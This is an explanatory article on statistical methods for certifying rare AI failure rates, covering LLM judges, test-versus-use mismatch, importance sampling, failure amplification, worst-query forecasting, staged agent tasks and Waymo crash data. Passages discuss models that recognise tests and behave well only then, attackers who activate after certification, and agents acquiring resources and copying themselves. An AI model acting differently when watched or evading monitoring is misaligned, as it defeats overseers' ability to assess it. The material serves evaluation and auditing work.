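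False alarms are an even bigger problem at low thresholds. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. It flags 1% of answers from a perfect system and 1.089% of those from a system with a failure rate of 0.001. By the formula, the auditor would need about 34,000 acceptable answers with human labels to give the perfect system an even chance of passing. Without the judge, a system would pass with no failures in 2,995 human-labelled answers.

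A more practical design is for people to check every answer the judge flags. False alarms then take time to review but don't affect the result. If the judge catches 90% of failures, 3,328 tests without a confirmed failure support a rate below 0.001. If it catches only half, the auditor needs 5,990. To estimate the share it catches, the auditor still needs known failures that resemble those the system would produce.

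Judges can also create a false difference between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable answers. For the second system, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable answers. Earlier researchers found a similar problem with real models. Their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Testers should therefore report the judge's accuracy on failures and on acceptable answers separately for each system.

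Some scoring faults cannot be detected from the published figures. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded faults in their own software while checking five safety benchmarks with two language models. The program that extracted answers from a model's text could read only 44% of them in one case, and it counted the rest as wrong. In another case, the software changed the questions as planned, but on two benchmarks one type of change never reached the scorer. Li and colleagues introduced a further fault while repairing the software, and noticed it only by inspecting the scorer's raw output.

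A fault like the first would be more dangerous in a safety test if the program counted unreadable answers as safe. If the program could read only 44% of the auditor's 520 answers, the finding of no failures would be based on only about 229 answers. The upper bound would then be 1.3% instead of 0.57%, even if the unreadable answers were no more likely than the others to be failures.

### Test inputs and real requests

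Even when every output is scored correctly, test results bound the failure rate only for the mix of inputs that the auditor sampled. Kaur shows that a clean result on one mix places no limit on the failure rate for another without an assumption that links the two. Suppose a system fails on every request in a certain language, which makes up 0.01% of test prompts but half of real requests. The system would have a 95% chance of passing 520 random test prompts, but it would fail on half of real requests.

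An auditor could link test results to use by assuming that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so 520 clean tests would support a bound of 5.7% on the rate in use. To support a rate below 0.001 in use, they would have to show a rate below 0.0001 in the test, which takes 29,956 clean tests.

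Another assumption is that the test prompts are at least as likely to cause failures as real requests. This is plausible for a benchmark of dangerous requests, since most users never make such requests. The assumption can be false if the developer trained the model on the benchmark's prompts, or if the system makes harmful mistakes on innocent requests that the benchmark doesn't include.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another widely used benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real conversations. Kaur measured similarity both by the words in each prompt and by a neural network's representation of its meaning. Prompts within each benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The two benchmarks were about as dissimilar to each other as to the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either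 represents ordinary use.

The comparison does not show whether failures are more or less common in real use. The conversations also come mostly from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Nobody has published a large collection of real attack traffic to check this against, and Kaur considers building one more important than enlarging the benchmarks. Kaur also recommends reporting whether a model responds consistently to requests that mean the same thing, because the model may have learned to refuse particular wordings rather than avoid the harm.

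Some prompts in safety tests don't ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts that its creators presented as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. They judged one of the ten prompts about political activities to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline, and two to be harmless. The original study had reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time and treated that as a sign of weak protection.

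Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Comparing rates based on different numbers of tries violates the first condition, much like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

Even with the same number of tries per prompt, two systems can rank differently depending on how the tester combines the results. Suppose one system always fails on 20 of 100 prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 20% of the time on every prompt. Both average a 20% failure rate. With 49 tries per prompt, the first system fails at least once on 20 prompts and the second almost certainly on all 100. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect within a single model in an experiment with 100 prompts. Changing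 how randomly the model chose its words usually left the average rate near 20%, but could greatly change the share of prompts with at least one failure.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may respond differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Its failure rate in the audit is then a tenth of its rate in use, so 520 clean tests support a bound of 5.7% on the rate in use, instead of 0.57%. If it recognises every test, clean tests support no bound on that rate.

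Running more tests may not help either. If the model reaches one conclusion about whether it is being tested and acts on it throughout, all the results depend on that conclusion. Kaur argues that this limits how much any number of tests can reveal about the model's safety. It is a practical example of the perfectly correlated tests in Salako and Zhao's worst case.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often tried to work out what a test was looking for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how often they ignored warnings. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The finding covers only one kind of behaviour, and the page gives no figures for it. It suggests that a test can help to rank models even when it gives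 the wrong failure rate, but a ranking is not enough to support a safety claim with a fixed threshold.

OpenAI also warns that newer models may detect that they are being tested in environments where earlier models did not. Each generation therefore needs a new check that test results match behaviour in use. The company replays real conversations with new models to make its tests more realistic, but simulated replies from software tools can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

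These problems are especially serious in tests for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against the goals that developers or users intend. *Investigating models for misalignment*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such tests as "still nascent". Unlike capability tests, which measure what a model can do, misalignment tests have to establish what it will do.

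### Behaviour that changes after certification

A system can also behave normally throughout an audit and change later because someone interferes with it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies an attacker who does nothing until the system has passed. Until then, the auditor sees exactly what an untouched system would produce, and so cannot use any statistical test to tell the two apart. Singh compares this to cars that met emissions standards only under test conditions.

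Singh calculates how much harm such an attacker can cause if nobody watches the system after certification. Let H be the number of uses after certification, p the normal failure rate, v the failure rate under attack, and 1 − γ the minimum probability that the audit passes an untouched system. The attacker can then cause an average of at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

additional failures. If an untouched system passes 80% of the time, and an attack raises its failure rate from 0.001 to 0.5, that is about 399 additional failures in 1,000 uses. A stricter test doesn't reduce this number unless it also passes fewer untouched systems.

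This doesn't contradict the error guarantee of a sequential test, which limits how often the test certifies a system whose failure rate is too high throughout the assessment. Here the rate rises only after the assessment. This limitation also depends on the attacker knowing or inferring when the system has passed, and still having access to it then.

Singh tested the idea on AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. Attacks that began after certification caused an average of 1.98 more security violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29).

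The obvious response is to keep monitoring the system and withdraw its approval if failures become too frequent. Singh proposes a monitor that spreads its bets over several possible failure rates, like the hedged bettor in the earlier example. The number of failures above an agreed reference level can then grow only a little faster than the square root of the number of uses. If the monitor bets on only one rate, an attacker can make the excess grow in proportion to the number of uses.

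Continuous monitoring with the hedged method reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 scheduled tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and current score. Withdrawing approval also reduced the number of tasks the agents carried out, so some of the drop in violations may reflect less use.

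## Estimating failure rates too small to observe directly

To show at 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one answer in 100,000, an auditor who samples at random needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. Recent methods try to replace most of those tests with extra information, such as how probable each answer was under the model or which inputs tend to cause failures. Most of these methods give an estimate of the failure rate rather than an upper confidence bound, and the estimate can be far too low without any sign of it in the results.

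### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the auditor tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur in real use, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. The weight is the case's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose medical questions make up 1% of requests, and a system fails on 5% of them and on nothing else. Its failure rate is 0.0005, and a test of 520 random requests would find no failures 77% of the time. If the auditor instead draws 260 medical questions and 260 other requests, about 13 will fail. Medical questions are 50 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure has a weight of 1/50, or 0.02. The estimate is 13 × 0.02 / 520, or 0.0005, with a standard error of about 27% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 26,700 requests for the same precision.

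Suppose the system also fails on 0.1% of the other requests, which makes the true failure rate about 0.0015. The 260 other requests in the sample would still contain no failures 77% of the time. The auditor would then report about 0.0005, a third of the true rate, with the same small standard error. A single failure among those requests would add 0.0038 to the estimate, making it almost three times the true rate. The method is correct on average over many audits, but most audits would underestimate the failure rate.

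Oversampling tells the auditor more about the failures they expected, but it can also weaken the guarantee by leaving fewer tests for everything else. If none of the 260 other requests fail, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 1.15%, twice the 0.57% that 520 random tests without a failure would give for all requests.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to a model's answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. In the first column, the model always chose the most likely next word.

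| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues build a less safe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. They find the main difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and partly remove that difference as the model writes. They keep this version close to the original, for example by letting the original take over after the first few words. They search on a tenth of the prompts for the settings that should give the least variable estimates. A harmful answer that is 10,000 times as likely under the less safe version as under the original counts as one ten-thousandth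 of a failure.

Estimates from 1,000 answers per prompt generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct counting and that it can estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 answers. It also matched or outperformed direct sampling in measuring how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts.

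The comparison on harmful requests left out prompts that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts, so it could not check the smallest estimates. For one prompt, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was five in a trillion. When another language model reworded that prompt in 25 ways, the worst version had an estimated probability of 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate when users phrase the request differently.

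The method gives an estimate, not an upper bound. It is correct on average because every answer the original model could write is also possible under the unsafe version, but some may be extremely unlikely there. Even if each next-word probability is an equal mix of the two models' probabilities, a 100-word answer could be up to 2^100 times less likely under the mixture than under the original model. If the steering makes one kind of harmful answer rarer, 1,000 samples may contain none, and the estimate will be too low without warning. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers.

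### Inputs that cause most of the failures

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to choose inputs instead of answers. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They varied the names and numbers in nine school-level maths problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. The model answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

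A few values caused most of the failures. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The cross-entropy method learns such patterns over ten rounds. The tester starts by choosing every name and number with equal probability, then after each round raises the probability of values that appeared in failures. Finally, the tester mixes in 10% to 50% of the original distribution, so that no version of the problem becomes too rare, and calculates a weighted estimate of the failure rate.

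The largest saving was 156-fold, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, where the failure rate was about 0.1%. In the other cases, the savings ranged from none to about 17-fold and were smallest when failures were common or spread out. Most standard errors were around 1% of the estimate.

These savings may be optimistic. Kim and colleagues calculated 100 confidence intervals for each setting and compared them with a reference rate from a billion draws of stored answers. They reported savings only for settings in which about 99% of the intervals contained the reference rate. An auditor without a reference rate couldn't tell which settings to trust.

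The smallest failure rate they estimated was 1.7 in 10,000, so measuring one in 100,000 remains a goal. They excluded nine combinations of model and problem that produced no failures in 100,000 versions. The cross-entropy method can't help in those cases because it has no failures to learn from. It can also settle on the first pattern it finds and rarely test inputs that cause a different kind of failure.

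The confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation and can be too narrow if the sample misses a kind of failure. The final mixing step does allow a valid bound, but if only 10% of the draws come from the original distribution, finding no failures gives a bound ten times as high as it would with the same number of random tests.

### Making a failure common and extrapolating back

Safety training can make failures too rare to count. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, undo that training's effect until failures are common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back to the trained model. In their main example, they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens in constant time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information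 about the secret. The trained model usually produces no failures in two thousand attempts.

To amplify failures, they combine the next-word probabilities of the model before and after training, p_M and p_N:

log p_α = log p_M + α × (log p_M − log p_N) − constant.

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. An α of −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the original, and positive values go beyond the original in the unsafe direction. To find a good α to measure at, they generate answers at several values and calculate how far the distribution has moved from the original model's. This shows roughly where failures become common but have not yet levelled off, and it doesn't require labelling the answers.

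They then label 1,024 new answers at the chosen value, α*, and count the failures. The word probabilities in each failed answer also show how quickly that answer becomes more likely as α rises. The average over all the failures gives the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. The estimate for any lower value β is

P(β) = P(α*) × exp[(β − α*) × s].

In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 answers failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, the estimated failure rate of the trained model, 5.5 steps away, would be 0.00003. But the measurement at α* can't rule out an average slope of only 1.2 over that distance, which would make the true rate 0.00016, five times as high.

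Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a particular task and version of the model. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, and the failure rates were as low as a few in 100,000. For the 12 targets that involved writing whole functions, ALE used about 19,000 answers in total, of which 7,200 needed labels. The direct count for just one of those targets used 200,000 answers. An earlier method, from Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, fits a line through failure rates measured at several levels of amplification. With the same number of labels, a version of that fit had a median error of 2.11-fold, compared with 1.35-fold for ALE.

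The largest underestimate among the whole functions was about eightfold. The trained model failed 8 times in 100,000, and each failed program used the safe function but mishandled an error. Amplification reproduced only one of those eight programs. Rare failures may therefore have different causes from common ones, so a slope measured on common failures may not apply to them.

Importance sampling was more accurate when amplification produced the same failures as the trained model, but could be much worse when it didn't. On one task, reweighting the amplified answers gave an estimate that was 1.3% of the directly counted rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of that rate. The interval was narrow because it reflected only the kinds of failure in the sample. In a separate experiment with stronger amplification, the median error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low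 because the sample missed a single important answer.

ALE also gives no upper bound. Its error depends partly on how much the line bends between α* and the target. If the curvature never exceeded a limit C, the bend could change a failure rate at distance Δ by a factor of at most exp(CΔ²/2). For C = 0.1 and Δ = 5.5, that factor is 4.5, before allowing for sampling error. But the amplified answers show the curvature only at α*, and nobody has proved a limit for the rest of the path.

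An auditor could instead treat each comparison with a direct count as a trial of the method. The method was off by more than a factor of three in four of 41 comparisons, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 21% on the share of targets it misses by that much. This bound assumes the 41 are a random sample of the targets an auditor would meet, but they all come from one model, some share the same amplified answers, and Reichherzer and colleagues picked the whole-function tasks by hand. They also excluded one pair of targets that the method would have overestimated by factors of 11 and 71, under a rule they added after seeing the direct count. An estimate of 0.00003 is still encouraging if the threshold is 0.001, because the method would have to be too low by a factor of 33 for the true rate to reach it. The same estimate is much weaker evidence for a threshold of 0.0001, where an error of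 a factor of 3.3 would be enough.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may also want to know how dangerous the worst query will be after release. Jones and colleagues forecast the largest elicitation probability among n queries from a much smaller evaluation. They turn each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and use extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel pattern, in which

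ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. The forecaster fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends the line to larger n.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.046 among 10,000 queries and 0.13 among 100,000.

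Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, such as a sentence naming two ingredients, which missed other wordings of the same instructions.

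Their forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, because some forecasts missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used sampled answers, the average error fell to about 1.5-fold. Forecasts of whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half were also correct 75% of the time.

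The resulting forecast has no confidence bound and relies on the assumption that future queries come from the same source as the evaluation queries. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method typically overestimates risk, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it if the evaluation misses a rare group of queries with a high failure rate. Suppose one query in 20,000 always causes a failure. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about five. The line through the ten highest scores could fit perfectly and still predict a worst-case probability of 0.13 when the true value is 1.

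Angell and colleagues' method could improve these forecasts by estimating the probability of any harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence. They tried a simpler forecast with 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using 30% to predict the worst risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

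The predictions were close to the observed results. But the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be with new topics. This version also can't extrapolate beyond the worst query in the evaluation. If no query in the evaluation exceeds τ, the predicted probability is zero for any n.

### Splitting a long task into stages

Some dangerous tasks require an AI agent to complete several steps, such as acquiring resources and copying itself to a new computer. An auditor can prepare the situation at the start of each step, run the agent from there several times, and count how often it completes that step. For the case where every run fails, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability that the agent completes the whole task. Unlike the estimates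 and forecasts above, this bound is valid, provided that the agent meets the assumptions of the paper's model.

Suppose an auditor tests each of a task's four steps ten times, and the agent fails every run. If its true success rate on every step were 8.8%, it would fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time. The rates may differ between steps, but for a given chance of 40 failures, their product is highest when they are equal. So at 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of completing all four steps in a row is at most 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give a bound of only 8.8%, and lowering it to one in 16,600 would take about 61,000 failed attempts.

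This bound covers one uninterrupted run, but an agent in use may try many times. The risk then depends on how much progress it loses after a failure. Suppose a task has four steps, and the agent gets 100 tries at individual steps, each with a 1% chance of success. Its chance of finishing the task is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but 1.8% if it keeps every completed step.

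Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues bound the risk by counting the places in a series of attempts where the successful runs could end. If a failure erases everything, the chance of completing k steps within B attempts is at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k,

where p₁ to p_k are the success rates for each step. If the agent keeps its progress, the first factor becomes C(B, k), the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. Checkpoints that save progress after some steps give bounds between these two. The table applies the method to four steps at 97.5% confidence.

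| After a failure, the agent | Attempts covered by 40 failed runs, with at most a 1% chance of completion | Failed runs needed to cover a million attempts, with at most a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Starts again | 169 | About 1,200 |
| Keeps all completed steps | 10 | About 16 million |

A more exact computer calculation raises the 169 to 185. For rare risks, the number of failed runs needed grows with the fourth root of the number of attempts if the agent must start again, with the square root if it has one checkpoint halfway through, and in direct proportion if it keeps all its progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove that the most efficient audits divide their runs almost equally among the steps in stages the agent is unlikely to finish. Stages it will almost certainly finish within its allowed attempts need hardly any runs.

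The audit assumes, but doesn't test, that the agent must complete every step in order and can't find another route. It also assumes that the agent's success rate on each step is no higher in real use than from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. This second assumption could fail if an agent learns from its mistakes, or if it reaches a later step with useful information that the auditor's prepared version leaves out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier evidence that estimates based on separate steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

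Limits on the average success rate for each step can't safely be multiplied together if one hidden condition could affect every step. Suppose a condition such as access to a certain tool determines whether the agent succeeds at every step or at none, and it holds in 5% of runs. Separate tests would then show a 5% success rate on each step, and multiplying the rates for four steps would give a chance of about one in 160,000 of completing the task, when the true chance is 5%. If the auditor can't rule out such a condition, the 40 failed runs support an upper bound of only 8.8%, the same as 40 failed attempts at the whole task.

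## Evidence from operation: automated driving

Operators of driverless cars can measure some rare failures directly, by counting crashes over many millions of miles. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but the published figures don't yet show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths.

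### Failures per mile

The Poisson model suits mileage data because it doesn't require the tester to divide the driving into separate trials. It assumes that crashes occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile. Over m miles, the expected number of crashes is λm, and the probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!

For rare failures, the Poisson model gives almost the same results as the binomial model. If a fleet crashes at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of no crashes in m miles is e^(−λm), which falls to 5% when λm is 2.996. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is at most λ, the fleet therefore has to drive 2.996/λ miles without a crash.

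In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was below the US rate. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (2.996 divided by 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

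The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. A larger improvement would take far fewer miles to demonstrate. If the fleet's death rate were 80% below the human rate, a test of 578 million miles that allowed at most two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that the fleet's rate was lower.

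Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since collected most of its miles while running a public taxi service. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives its total as 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so Waymo added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months.

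Carmakers can reduce the mileage they need by testing components separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's approach with a simplified example of three sensors. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car doesn't brake is about 1 in 90,000, and testing the whole system would take about 100 times as much data to reach the same estimate. But if fog blinded two sensors together in 1 of every 1,000 encounters on average, the true failure rate would be about 90 times the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 37% chance of including no such case.

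### Road tests with prior beliefs

Zhao and colleagues addressed the RAND question using conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the worst prior consistent with a few stated beliefs. In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also believes the rate can't be below one death in 10^15 miles, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre or engine failure. The table shows the miles needed for 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than the human rate. The figures for one death follow from the same formulas.

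| Method | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, as in the RAND study | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

An assessor with strong prior confidence needs only a quarter of RAND's mileage if nobody dies. After one death, however, the assessor needs more than three times the classical mileage, because a single failure removes most of the prior confidence.

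The requirement of 69 million miles depends much more on the assessor's 90% prior confidence than on the target of a hundredth of the human rate. If the assessor were 90% confident only that the rate was at most a twentieth of the human rate, the requirement would rise to just 72 million miles. Without good evidence for the 90% confidence, 69 million miles would not be enough.

### Waymo's record

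The main outside analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. It uses Waymo's own figures for the Waymo mileage. Waymo publishes a newer analysis of all 271.3 million miles, based on the crash reports it must file with the US government. Both analyses count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

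| Outcome | Analysis | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash a person would report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Death | Teoh and colleagues | 0 | 1.1 | 0 (0–3.3) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 80 | 437 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
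| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

The Waymo counts are derived from the percentages and differences that Waymo published. The intervals for these counts and for deaths come from the Poisson model and assume the human rate is known exactly.

The data are enough to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes and fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than the human benchmarks. Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of their analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. That version found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, and the newer figure is 95%.

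Waymo's published data don't show whether its fatal crash rate is significantly lower than the human rate. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had a 33% chance of covering Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash, and about six would be expected over 271.3 million miles. A Waymo total of zero or one over the longer distance would be significantly lower than the human rate, but two or three would not. Waymo reports three crashes with serious injury or death, and any number of them could have been fatal. It doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result.

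Results for particular types of crash can also be inconclusive. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, against 2.5 expected, and the interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger data set has nine crashes that injured cyclists, against 65 expected, which is clear evidence of a lower rate.

In comparisons of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's data, the smaller of the two sets. Waymo shows that its intervals would hardly change if the human data covered 100 million miles instead of billions. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) is therefore mistaken in suggesting that the comparison is limited because Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, far more than Waymo.

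### The human benchmark

The intervals don't account for errors in the human benchmark, which may be larger than the statistical uncertainty. The most obvious source of error is underreporting. About half of human drivers' crashes and 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas until June 2025 US rules required driverless-car companies to report even minor contact. Waymo therefore leaves out minor crashes and raises the human injury rate to correct for unreported crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure does not include this correction.

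Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents. Waymo's rate would have matched the human rate if they had counted 203, so their conclusion that Waymo's rate was lower would hold even if they had misjudged many of the crashes.

But the companies write these descriptions themselves. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to extract facts from similar reports. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified this from the text in only seven of them. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they rely on the same descriptions.

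Comparisons of driverless and human crash rates also have to count the same thing. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look 1.7 times as dangerous. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 AI incidents per million autonomous miles but warns against comparing this with human crash rates, partly because the incidents include near misses from several jurisdictions while the miles come only from California.

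Waymo's results and those of Teoh and colleagues differ much more for San Francisco than they do overall. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% in the IIHS data, which contain only five Waymo injury crashes there. For all crashes that people would report to the police, the IIHS reduction in San Francisco is 35%. The overall rate ratios for injury crashes are 0.18 and 0.19.

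Neither analysis covers freeways, so the results say nothing about driving at those speeds. Waymo's cities also have little snow.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause injury. But it can't explain most of the 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deployed fell by the same percentage.

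Human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk or distracted, and many drive older cars. The figures therefore compare Waymo with current traffic, not with a careful driver in a new car. An analysis of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of the newest cars and 92% fewer than drivers overall, so newer vehicles alone explain little of the difference.

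### Miles under older software

Waymo changes its software regularly but analyses all its driverless miles together. If crashes are independent, the total number of crashes still follows a Poisson distribution, but the estimated rate is an average across software versions, weighted by miles. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so the average mostly reflects fairly recent software.

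A crash rate pooled across versions could hide a serious problem in the newest one. Suppose an update raised the rate of serious-injury crashes to the human level of 0.21 per million miles. Over the next 10 million miles, the fleet would have about two such crashes, and the pooled rate would still be more than 90% below the human rate.

Assessing each version separately takes longer. If a new version drove 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, that would show its rate was below the human level, and the current fleet drives that far in a little under four weeks. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take 136 million miles without one, or about eight months, based on the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data. Waymo argues that researchers routinely pool different versions when they study safety technology, and says that it evaluates each new release separately before using it.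 Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it doesn't show that the latest release is safe.

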